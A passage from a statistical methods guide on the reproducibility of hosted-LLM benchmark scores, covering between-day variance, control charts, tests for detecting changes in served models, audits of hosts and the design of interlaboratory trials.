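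Suppose that s_r is 1.0 percentage point, as in the earlier 500-question example, and that the six daily averages have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of only 1.0/√4 = 0.5 points. The between-day variance is 1.4² − 1.0²/4 = 1.71, so s_day is 1.3 points and s_I is √(1.71 + 1.0) = 1.65 points. The limit is still 2.8 points for two runs on the same day, but 4.6 points for two runs on different days.

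Making more runs in one afternoon doesn't help with this. The table shows how well the average of 24 runs would estimate the model's average score over the whole period.

| How the evaluator spreads 24 runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| All on one day | √(1.71 + 1.0/24) = 1.32 points |
| Four on each of six days | √(1.71/6 + 1.0/24) = 0.57 points |
| Two on each of 12 days | √(1.71/12 + 1.0/24) = 0.43 points |
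| One on each of 24 days | √(1.71/24 + 1.0/24) = 0.34 points |

Someone who made all 24 runs in one afternoon and knew only s_r would report a standard error of 1.0/√24 = 0.20 points, less than a sixth of the true figure. Spreading the runs over more days requires no extra requests. One run a day gives the most precise average but can't separate s_day from s_r, so two runs on each of 12 days is a good compromise.

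Twelve days also give a better estimate of s_day than six. With six days, the true standard deviation of the daily averages could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one, but with 12 the range narrows to 0.7 to 1.7 times. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that uses simulated ratings, shows the same problem with prompts and models. Agreement across five runs looked excellent for every combination of prompt and model. But the simulation had only four levels of one factor and three of the other, and the confidence intervals for the variance each contributed were very wide.

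### A reported weekly rhythm in GPT-4o

If scores followed a daily or weekly cycle, the choice of testing hours would matter a great deal. Such a cycle could arise because demand for hosted models peaks during working hours, and a provider under heavy load might save computation in ways that make answers worse, such as sending requests to a compressed version of the model.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for these cycles in a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so an alias switching to a different model can't explain their results. They used one multiple-choice question from the German Physics Olympiad about connecting two batteries to two light bulbs, with four statements each worth a quarter of the marks. They sent it ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, at a temperature of 1, and collected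 6,930 answers.

The average score was 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no long-term trend. Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves and measures the strength, or power, of each. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. By their calculation, these waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance and had a combined peak-to-trough swing of 0.139. They interpret the pattern as a daily rhythm that changes shape over the week, and conclude that researchers can't assume a fixed model snapshot performs equally well at all times.

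The published numbers give little support for a cycle. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so an average of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10 = 0.082, or a variance of 0.0068, even if the model never changed. In the paper's figures, the power of the six waves adds up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance of the series, the total is 0.0069, and chance variation between answers accounts for nearly all of it. If a real cycle had contributed a fifth of the variance on top of that noise, the total would have been over 0.008.

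The significance test also did not correct for the number of frequencies tested. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the series 1,000 times and set each frequency's threshold at the power that shuffled data exceeded 5% of the time. This works for a single frequency chosen in advance, but they tested about 88. Noise alone would put about four frequencies over their thresholds on average, and six or more in over a quarter of cases.

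The peaks were not especially tall either. With the study's settings, pure noise of this size has an average power of about 0.00012 at each frequency, and about one frequency in 20 would exceed 0.0002. The six reported peaks range from 0.00021 to 0.00027. By a rough calculation, between a third and a half of such series would have a peak as tall as the highest one from noise alone. The swing of 0.139 comes from adding six waves that were selected for being large, so it probably exaggerates any real effect.

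The measured periods only partly fit the proposed explanation. There was no peak at 24 hours. A daily rhythm that varies over a seven-day week should produce peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours, and the study found them at 21.0 and 30.9. The paper attributes the 9.6-hour peak to a 12-hour wave that varies over the week, and places the resulting peaks near 10.6 and 9.2 hours. But its formula gives 12.9 and 11.2 hours, so the 9.6-hour peak has no close match.

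These results do not prove that the model's performance was constant. The total variance is also compatible with irregular changes with a standard deviation of up to about 0.03, or 3 points on a 100-point scale. A regular daily cycle of that size would have produced a much taller peak than any the study found. Because the study used only one question, even a real cycle might be weak evidence about a benchmark of several hundred questions.

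The data and code are public, so anyone can redo the test with a correction for the number of frequencies. New data from other models would be more informative, and Tschisgale and Wulff suggest comparing hosted models with local ones running on unshared servers. The closest thing to an independent check is a smaller test in *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which ran one set-up based on GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because the load was lighter, but average performance stayed about the same. The averages excluded failed runs (five on the Monday and four on the Wednesday), so they could have missed a problem that made runs fail. Still, the test is some evidence that load can change a model's speed without changing the quality of its answers.

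Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing measurements evenly over at least a full week. This is sensible even if no daily or weekly cycle has been proven, because it takes little extra effort and protects the results against such a cycle.

### Eighteen months of bandgap predictions

The evidence of change is clearer over longer periods. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, gave GPT models the same prompts and test set at intervals over 18 months. The models predicted the bandgap of each compound from its formula. The bandgap, measured in electronvolts (eV), is the energy an electron needs to become free to carry current. The researchers made ten runs for each compound, took the most common answer, and summarised the errors as a root-mean-square error, for which lower is better.

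| Model | Average error | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's 43% variation to a change at the endpoint on 20 November 2024, when the error shifted by "nearly half an RMSE unit" within a day. The size of the jump is uncertain because 43% of 1.9 eV would be about 0.8 eV, which is more than the half unit they describe.

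It is also unclear whether the requests went to an alias or a fixed snapshot. The team says it recorded version strings, but its account of the tracking identifies the model only as "GPT-4o". The date matches the name of an OpenAI snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which would fit an alias that moved to a new version. If so, the jump was a real change in the product over time and is not evidence about the stability of a fixed snapshot. If the requests named an older snapshot, the result would be far more worrying, because the provider would have changed the behaviour of a model that was supposed to stay fixed.

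The smaller figures are harder to interpret. They are largest deviations, not standard deviations, and tend to grow as an evaluator adds more dates. To tell whether GPT-4's 9% was more than noise, a reader would need to know how much its error varied between repeats on the same date.

A jump like GPT-4o's also doesn't fit the formula for s_I, which treats each day's effect as a random draw around one mean. Suppose a model scores about 70% on three days, the provider updates it, and it scores about 64% on the next three. The formula would give an s_day of about 3.3 points, but that figure wouldn't describe the day-to-day variation of either version, and it would depend on how many test days fell on each side of the update. Evaluators should therefore plot the daily averages by date before calculating anything else, and split the period if they see a clear step. Control charts and identity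 tests, covered in a later section, can detect smaller steps.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Zhu and Zhang found no more disagreement between days than within a day, which seems to conflict with both of the longer studies. Part of the explanation is that their two experiments sampled one dated snapshot on two days and five days, probably too few to catch a change that happens every few months. Their result is compatible with a jump in November 2024, particularly if that jump came from an alias.

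The result is also compatible with a daily cycle, because sessions on the same day were at least two hours apart. If quality had varied by the hour, disagreement would have increased within days as well as between them, and the comparison could have shown no difference. The result is better evidence against a lasting shift from one day to the next.

The measured variation also depends on the task and how it is scored. Zhu and Zhang set the temperature to zero and counted only exact matches between rankings. About a fifth of the rankings changed even within a day, so a small shift between days would have been hard to detect. In the five-day experiment, the 95% interval for the extra disagreement between days ran from −1 to 3 percentage points. Tschisgale and Wulff averaged marks on one question at a temperature of 1, and Venugopal and colleagues measured the size of numerical errors. A change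 in the serving stack could affect one of these measures without affecting the others.

Repeatability can also vary from day to day, although the formulas assume a single s_r. In Zhu and Zhang's five-day experiment, agreement within a day ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, and none of their records or prior checks had marked the worst day as unusual. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* reports a larger change in a follow-up with 49 shorter prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed through Amazon's cloud, returned identical output in all five runs of every prompt on the first day, but on the second day two runs of the same prompt differed 24% of the time. An evaluator who sees such a change should report s_r for each day beside the average, because the average alone would overstate the variation on the first day and understate it on the second.

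## Checking whether the served model has changed

If a hosted model's score falls from 70% in March to 66% in May, the provider may have changed the model, but an update to the evaluator's own software could also have caused the drop. Chemists have the same problem when an instrument's readings change. They usually handle it with a control sample, a large stock of stable, well-mixed material whose value they know from many earlier measurements. They measure some of it with each batch of unknown samples. If the control's reading differs from its usual value, they look for a fault in the instrument before reporting results for the batch.

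The evaluator asks the hosted model a fixed set of control questions at regular intervals. Each time, the evaluator also puts the questions to a control model on the same day, using the same harness and grader. The control model is an open-weight model that the evaluator runs from saved weights on a machine with frozen software.

| Hosted model | Control model | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
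| Score shifts | Score shifts the same way | The evaluator's harness, scoring code or grader has changed |
| Score shifts | No shift | The served model has changed, or something that only its requests pass through, such as an account setting |
| No shift | Score shifts | The control model's own server has changed, or a change in the harness has cancelled out a change in the hosted model |
| No shift | No shift | Nothing has changed by enough to show on these questions |

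The questions should be neither too easy nor too hard for the control model, since a score of 99% leaves almost no room to show an improvement. The control model should also run on a dedicated server, because even a self-hosted model's answers vary more under load. When the control and hosted models' scores both shift, rescoring a batch of saved answers helps find the cause. If the saved answers now get different grades, the fault is in the scoring.

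### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots scores in date order, with a centre line at the long-run average and action limits usually three standard deviations either side. Suppose a model averages 70% on the control questions and single runs on different days have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The action limits are then 65.5% and 74.5%. If nothing changes, about one run in 370 falls outside them by chance.

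If an update lowers the true score by 3 points, to 67%, the lower limit is only 1.5 points, or one standard deviation, below the new average. A normally distributed score falls at least that far below its average about 16% of the time, so each run has about a 16% chance of triggering an alarm. The first alarm comes after about six runs on average, but the chance of no alarm in six runs is 0.84⁶, or 35%, and in 12 runs it is still about 13%. An evaluator who tests once a week could easily miss a 3-point fall for two months.

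The chart is slow because it treats each run separately. Three runs in a row at 67% trigger nothing, although together they are good evidence of a fall. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the shortfalls:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (70 − y_t) − 0.75)

Here y_t is the latest score and C_t is the running sum, which starts at zero. The 0.75 is an allowance of half a standard deviation, which stops ordinary noise from building up in the sum. The alarm sounds when the sum passes 7.5 points, or five standard deviations. If every run scores exactly 67%, each adds 2.25 points, so the sum reaches 9 on the fourth run and the alarm sounds. A second sum detects rises in the same way.

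| True fall in the score | Average runs to an alarm, control chart | Average runs to an alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1.5 points | 44 | 10 |
| 3 points | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 4.5 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum is far better at finding small, lasting changes, and the ordinary chart is slightly faster at finding big ones, so it makes sense to keep both. But the cumulative sum depends heavily on an accurate centre line. An average of six runs has a standard error of 0.6 points, and a centre line 0.6 points too high would use up most of the allowance in every run. It is safer to estimate the centre line from twenty or more runs.

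*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a related method to monitor endpoints with a fixed set of prompts. It converts each new batch of evidence into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, and accumulates these values. If the evaluator multiplies successive e-values, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 when nothing has changed. The evaluator can therefore check the product after every run and stop at any time. Doing the same with an ordinary significance test would produce more false alarms.

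### Testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same model

A score records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Several statistical tests use more of the output, so they can detect changes that barely move the score. Researchers designed most of these tests to catch a company serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this substitution from drift under a single model name, where the provider considers the model unchanged. Evaluators of closed models mostly face drift, and because they have no trusted copy of the model, they can compare the endpoint's outputs only with its earlier ones.

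Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that can work with those. The evaluator sends 25 prompts about ten times each, at a temperature of 1, and keeps the first 50 tokens of every answer. Some time later the evaluator does the same again. To compare two answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

distance = (average matches between two old answers) + (average matches between two new answers) − 2 × (average matches between an old and a new answer)

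If the served model has not changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the distance is close to zero. If old answers averaged 12 matches with each other, new answers also averaged 12 with each other, and old answers averaged 9 with new ones, the distance would be 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the evaluator shuffles the old and new labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a distance at least that large.

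In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change in about three-quarters of attempts. The changes included watermarks and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money). Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports worse results for quantized versions of some smaller models. Power was below 20% and usually near 5%, which is how often a test at the usual 5% significance level would report a change if nothing had changed. The test's power evidently depends heavily on the model and the kind of change, so an evaluator should try it on a known change before relying on it.

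Rank-based tests need the evaluator's own copy of the model, so nobody outside the company can run them on a closed model. *DiFR* (2025) describes the procedure used in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). For each prompt, the evaluator gets one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, and scores them all by how highly the local copy ranks their tokens. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere when the answers are sorted by score. Over many prompts its positions should spread evenly, and bunching at one end is evidence of a difference. Sending each prompt to the endpoint only once makes the audit look more like ordinary traffic.

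A far cheaper method uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary between identical requests, so the test compares averages over about ten requests before a possible change and ten after.

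The team made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, some changed only very slightly, and measured how well each method distinguished them from the originals. Each method's score was the chance that it gave a changed model a higher distance than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 50%. Log-probability tracking scored 91.5% and model equality testing 67.0%. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with model equality testing. The main drawback of log-probability tracking is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

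The same experiment gives some support to using plain control questions. Repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and comparing the accuracy on each one separately reached 87.8%. Evaluators who use control questions should therefore check the results for each question as well as the average, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others.

For endpoints that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature, even a small update can noticeably change how often each is chosen, because the ratio of their probabilities is e^(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their raw scores and T is the temperature. If a small update raises one of two tied tokens by 0.02, its probability at a temperature of 1 goes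 from 50% to 50.5%, a change that would take an enormous sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it goes from 50% to 88%. If one token had already led by 2, it would have been chosen practically every time at that temperature, both before and after the update.

To find such prompts, the team sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. The method depends on the endpoint applying a very low temperature, but many commercial deployments reject or ignore a setting of zero.

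All these tests face the difficulty of defining "the same" model, because honest companies serve identical weights with different software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable host. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) treats the whole range of legitimate set-ups as "unchanged" and looks for differences beyond that range.

| Test | Access needed | Requests | Reported performance | Main limits |
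|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text only | About 250 before and 250 after | Median power of 77.4% | Weak against small changes |
| Rank-based test | Text, plus a local copy of the model | One per prompt | Rejected 4 of 5 endpoints with signs of hidden prompts | Open-weight models only |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | About 10 before and 10 after | 91.5% on the measure above | Few endpoints qualify; light fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) is hard to detect |
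| Tied first tokens | Text at very low temperature | Under 1,500 to set up, at most endpoints | Similar to log-probability methods, at 1/30 of the cost of other text-only tests | Fails if the endpoint ignores the temperature |
| *API-TAIL* | Text, plus a local copy for scoring | A few hundred | Detected another model answering 10% of requests; met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest endpoints | Open-weight models only |

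The performance figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A positive result also doesn't identify the cause. *AgentProv* (2026) tested nine OpenRouter endpoints and compared the number of prompt tokens each provider reported with the number in the messages sent. Five reported extra tokens, a sign that the provider had added a hidden prompt. Model equality testing rejected all five, and the rank-based test rejected four, accepting one with only seven extra tokens, although the models behind all five may well have been genuine. The token count is easy to log and useful as a separate check, because a sudden change in the count for an identical request suggests a new hidden prompt.

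### Audits of companies that host the same model

Open-weight models allow a stronger check, because an auditor can compare each company's hosted version with an authentic copy of the weights. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would produce, on average, less than one failure among the 31 endpoints. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses.

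Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But on a set of programming problems, distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between endpoints, so an evaluator can't tell from a failed test how many points the accuracy differs by.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, checks how hosts of its open-weight model, Kimi K2, handle tool calls, which matter most to people who build agents. A tester uses Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* to send a fixed set of requests to each host and record when the model calls a tool and whether the call is valid. EvalScope's *K2 Verifier* explains the headline score as an F1, which balances missed tool calls against unwanted ones, with Moonshot's own service as the standard. If Moonshot's service calls a tool in 1,286 cases and a host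 does so in 1,000, of which 900 match, the host's score is 2 × 900/(1,286 + 1,000), or 79%.

SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI* lists scores from 4,000 requests per host:

| Host | Similarity to the official service |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 99.26% |
| NovitaAI | 92.87% |
| Groq | 89.39% |
| Fireworks | 88.83% |
| Nebius | 70.49% |
| Chutes | 49.12% |
| AtlasCloud | 48.93% |

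Moonshot's two services agreed almost completely, so ordinary variation between requests can't explain scores near 49%. But a host could have scored badly in good faith by installing the standard vLLM serving software. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran K2 on that software and got results very different from those of Moonshot's main service, which had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. Moonshot AI's later *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* adds image questions and long mathematical answers to the tests, which expose faults that short benchmarks miss, and describes giving hosts early access so that they can find problems before a release.

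The 2026 audits suggest that differences between hosts are still common. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, measures average and extreme differences from the official service separately. For the average, the auditors send each of 12 prompts 50 times and compare how often each kind of answer appears. The score is corrected for the small sample, and zero means no difference. Sina's *你花钱买的AI模型，真的是你以为的那个模型吗* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the study, gives −0.0007 for the official service tested against itself and between 0.12 and 0.57 for six other routes. All six differed significantly from the official service. DeepInfra's openly compressed version was the closest and Alibaba's was the furthest. These results apply to 12 prompts in one period, and the auditors do not say whether compression, sampling settings or something else caused the differences.

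To check for extreme outputs, *Ventor-QTest* generates 20 long answers and uses a trusted copy of the model to measure how unlikely each one is. A host with one badly configured machine among many could look fine on average and still produce a few very strange answers. The paper suggests that such answers may matter more in long tasks, where one bad step can spoil the rest.

Hosts also change over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes at Fireworks in 4.1 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 at Chutes in 13 endpoint-years, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. Some of these may have been harmless software updates. *Token Arena* (2026) proposes continuously publishing how each host differs from the developer's own service. It compares the two on 1,024 prompts and, on a 100-point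 scale, calls a host "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "drifted" from 95 to just under 99.5, and "quantized or modified" below 95. It does not penalise hosts that disclose compression in the product name, which seems right, since customers can then choose accordingly.

### How two declines at Anthropic came to light

Closed models have no such independent audits, but providers sometimes explain afterwards what went wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse, and in April 2026 it described three changes that had affected Claude Code, its coding product. The table lists the five of these six whose dates are known.

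| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 days |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the likeliest token | 25 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 10 to 18 days |
| Claude Code used less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
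| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 20 April | Up to 25 days |

Users noticed the 2025 faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. Anthropic said its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults. It opened an investigation in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began.

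An outside evaluator with a control chart would probably have done no better. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that the routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those had produced wrong answers, a score of 70% would have fallen by less than 0.6 points, and the chart described earlier would have taken about 200 runs to raise an alarm. A load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. If the wrong servers were 10 points less accurate, the score in that hour would have been 1.6 points lower. At that level the chart would have taken about 38 runs to raise an alarm, and the fix came within days.

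The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average does not show. Routing was "sticky", so once a request reached a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to a wrong server, while on Amazon's cloud the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18%. Two evaluators using different platforms could therefore have disagreed about whether Sonnet 4 had got worse and both been right. One evaluator could also have seen a single very bad run among normal ones, which is a reason to investigate an outlier before discarding it.

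The stray characters were easier to detect, because a search can find Thai or Chinese letters in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic added an automatic check for them. An evaluator can run the same check on saved transcripts, along with checks for empty answers and broken code.

API tests would not have detected the 2026 changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to the software around the model and says that the API was unaffected. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, after internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. The deletion of earlier reasoning came from a bug in a change meant only for sessions left idle for over an hour, and a third change altered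 the system prompt to make answers shorter. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. To support a claim about a product, testers have to send the control questions through the product, and some of the questions have to imitate long, interrupted sessions.

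Providers' status pages are also worth saving, though they may contain little detail. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a "potential issue" affecting three parts of its API. "Degraded performance" can mean slow or failed responses as well as worse answers, so the notice is useful mainly for its date, which can be checked against the chart.

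### What an unchanged result leaves open

An unchanged score on the control questions, like the matching start and end runs discussed earlier, rules out only changes big enough to detect. An evaluator can work out how big by comparing the average of r runs made before a date with the average of r runs made after it. If s is the standard deviation between runs on different days, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

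2.8 × s × √(2/r)

where 2.8 is now the sum of 1.96, for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for 80% power. With s at 1.5 points and six runs on each side, that is 2.4 points. "We would probably have noticed a change of 2.4 points on these questions" is a claim the evidence can support, and "the model did not change" is not.

The result of a test for model changes applies only to the questions used. For example, a set of algebra problems will not reveal a stricter biology filter, however often the evaluator repeats them. The tied-token analysis shows mathematically that, at a temperature near zero, a prompt with one clearly leading token reveals almost nothing about small changes in the weights. The test could also miss a change that the provider applies only to some customers.

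A deceptive host that knows a fixed set of audit questions can recognise them and send only those to the genuine model. Keeping the questions secret helps until they leak or the host works them out from repeated traffic. According to the Sina report, the Tencent team concedes that no outside test, including its own, solves this problem. The risk is probably greater with an obscure reseller than with a developer's own API, but the same statistics apply to both.

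Stronger evidence would have to come from the provider. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system in which the provider proves that it ran the promised computation, without revealing the weights. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model, whereas *IMMACULATE* reports only a minor overhead for language models. Evaluators can't impose such a system on a provider, so for now they have to rely on the control questions.

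## Designing a comparison between laboratories

Control charts and repeated runs show how much one evaluator's scores vary, but not how far another evaluator's scores would differ from them, because anything peculiar to the first set-up stays the same in every run. Measuring that difference takes several laboratories. Analytical chemists have a standard design for this, the collaborative trial, in which every laboratory applies the same written method to identical samples and the organiser calculates s_r and s_R from the results.

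Horwitz (1995), in *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies*, gives the rules for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). ISO and AOAC International, an association that validates methods of chemical analysis, cooperated on such protocols, according to OIV's *Harmonised guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis*, from the International Organisation of Vine and Wine. A trial has six steps:

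1. One laboratory develops the method, measures how much its own results vary from day to day, and writes clear instructions. If its own results already vary too much, results from several laboratories will be no better.
2. The developers run a ruggedness test. They change small details on purpose to find out how tightly the method has to control them.
3. The organiser sends identical samples to at least eight laboratories, or five if eight are impossible to find. The samples normally cover at least five materials, such as one food with five levels of a contaminant.
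4. Each laboratory measures each material at least twice, preferably without knowing which samples are duplicates.
5. The organiser looks for outliers. Cochran's test flags a laboratory whose repeated results are unusually scattered, and Grubbs' test flags one whose average is unusually far from the others.
6. The organiser publishes all the valid data, with s_r, s_R, the two limits and the number of outlying laboratories.

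The outlier tests may remove at most two laboratories in nine. Horwitz prefers to ask a laboratory what happened, because a known mistake is a better reason to exclude a result than a statistical test. But the cause can't always be found. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* (Chabirand, Loiseau and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of seven tests for a grapevine disease. One excluded laboratory had skipped a step of the method. Another had reported the disease in all nine samples that were healthy or had a different infection, and nobody found a clear technical explanation.

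### Testing the method or testing the laboratories

A collaborative trial tests a method, while a proficiency test uses similar samples to test the laboratories. In a proficiency test, each participant usually chooses its own method, and the organiser compares the result with an accepted value. IUPAC advises against vague names such as "round robin", which could mean either. In AI evaluation, if five evaluators each test a model with their own harness and disagree, the spread describes those evaluators and their harnesses and is not the s_R of any single method.

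Proficiency tests commonly report a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / acceptable standard deviation

By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one above 3 or below −3 requires action. If the accepted score were 71.5% and the acceptable standard deviation 2 points, an evaluator who got 76.5% would have a z-score of 2.5, which counts as questionable.

The accepted value for a benchmark score is hard to establish. The average of all participants' scores could be used, but if most laboratories made the same mistake, a laboratory that avoided it would get a bad z-score. Grading is easier to test, because experts can mark a set of saved transcripts to provide the accepted values, and each laboratory can run its grader on the same transcripts.

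Thompson's (2006) protocol for proficiency tests has a section on collusion and falsified results, but evaluators' scores could also converge without any dishonesty. An evaluator who gets 64% when the developer has published 70% will probably look for faults in the harness, while one who gets 70% will probably stop looking. Organisers can reduce this bias by using unpublished questions and collecting every score before revealing any.

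### A ruggedness test for coding agents

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) is in effect a ruggedness test of one detail, the computing resources available to the agent. Coding agents run their programs inside a container, an isolated software environment with a set amount of memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount for each task.

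Anthropic noticed that its benchmark scores did not match the official leaderboard and that container errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. Its system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same.

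| Resources allowed | Tasks with infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly improved the score, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. With resources above that level, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so more than half of that rise must have come from something other than fewer crashes. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages and run heavy test suites, so it could solve tasks that it could not solve before.

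The memory limit can also favour one model over another. In a task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models install a full set of data-science packages and run out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The limit is therefore part of what the benchmark measures, and the written method has to state it.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction across its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

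It recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts of resources for each task, one guaranteed to the container and a higher one at which the system kills it. The two should be close enough that scores at either end "fall within noise of each other". That criterion is easier to meet with fewer runs, because more noise can hide a larger effect. It would be safer to set the largest acceptable effect in advance, say 1 point, and do enough runs to rule out anything bigger.

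Benchmark developers have started to act on such findings. When Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, the largest gains came where outdated software, mismatched resources or faulty instructions had caused the failures. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench calibrated its resources using Anthropic's method and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. Its version numbers now show what evaluators must do after a change. A new first number means they must rerun the test, a new second number means they only need to regrade saved answers, and a new third number means old results still stand. Any written method for a trial could number its versions the same way.

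An evaluator can use a standard plan to test seven details in eight runs instead of studying each detail separately. The details might be the memory limit, time limit, number of tasks running at once, cloud region, version of a software library, retry rule and order of the questions. Each detail has its normal setting in four runs and an altered setting in the other four. Within each group of four, each of the other six details has its normal setting twice and its altered setting twice, so its effect cancels out when the evaluator compares the two groups.

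The estimated effect of a detail is the difference between two averages of four runs, with a standard error of s_r × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.71 s_r. If s_r is 1.0 point, an effect larger than about 1.4 points is worth investigating. Changing one detail at a time would take 32 runs for the same precision, with four normal runs and four for each altered detail. The eight-run plan assumes that the effect of each detail does not depend on the others. If extra memory helps only when the time limit is also longer, some of the effect will be attributed to the wrong detail.

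### A hosted model as the shared sample

Once the method is written and its sensitive details are controlled, the organiser has to make the endpoint as much like a batch of identical samples as possible.

| Step in a chemical trial | Equivalent for a hosted model |
|---|---|
| One batch of material, measured before it degrades | One snapshot on one platform, tested by everyone in the same few days at hours assigned at random |
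| Several materials | Several snapshots, from weak to strong |
| Each laboratory's own equipment and staff | Each laboratory's own account, machines, region and operator |
| Samples of a stable control | The same open-weight model, run by every laboratory from weights with the same hash |
| Blind duplicates | At least two full runs, with scores submitted before anyone sees another laboratory's |

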